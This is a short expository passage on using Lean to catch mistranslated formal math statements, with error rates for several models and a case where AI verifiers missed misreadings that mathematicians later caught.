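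Lean can also help expose some mismatches. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test for problems with exactly one answer. If Lean accepts a proof that the answer is 3 and another that it is 5, the formal statement must be wrong. This test flagged 1.8% of the problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.4% of the statements translated by open models. Only 46% of the open models' statements had any answer with an accepted proof, so the test flagged about 12% of those it could judge. Two model judges had approved some of the flagged statements, but both reversed all 17 of those verdicts when they were told that Lean had accepted proofs of two different answers.

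The test can't detect a formal statement that has a single answer but states the wrong problem. A model verifier may also miss a misreading that it shares with the generator. Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems, most from mathematicians at ETH Zurich, and received reviews of 21 attempts. Five were complete solutions and two more looked promising. The reviewers found no false proofs among the attempts presented as solutions, but two proofs correctly solved an easier problem than the one intended. The verifier had interpreted these problems the same way as the generator, and only the mathematicians who had posed them spotted the difference.
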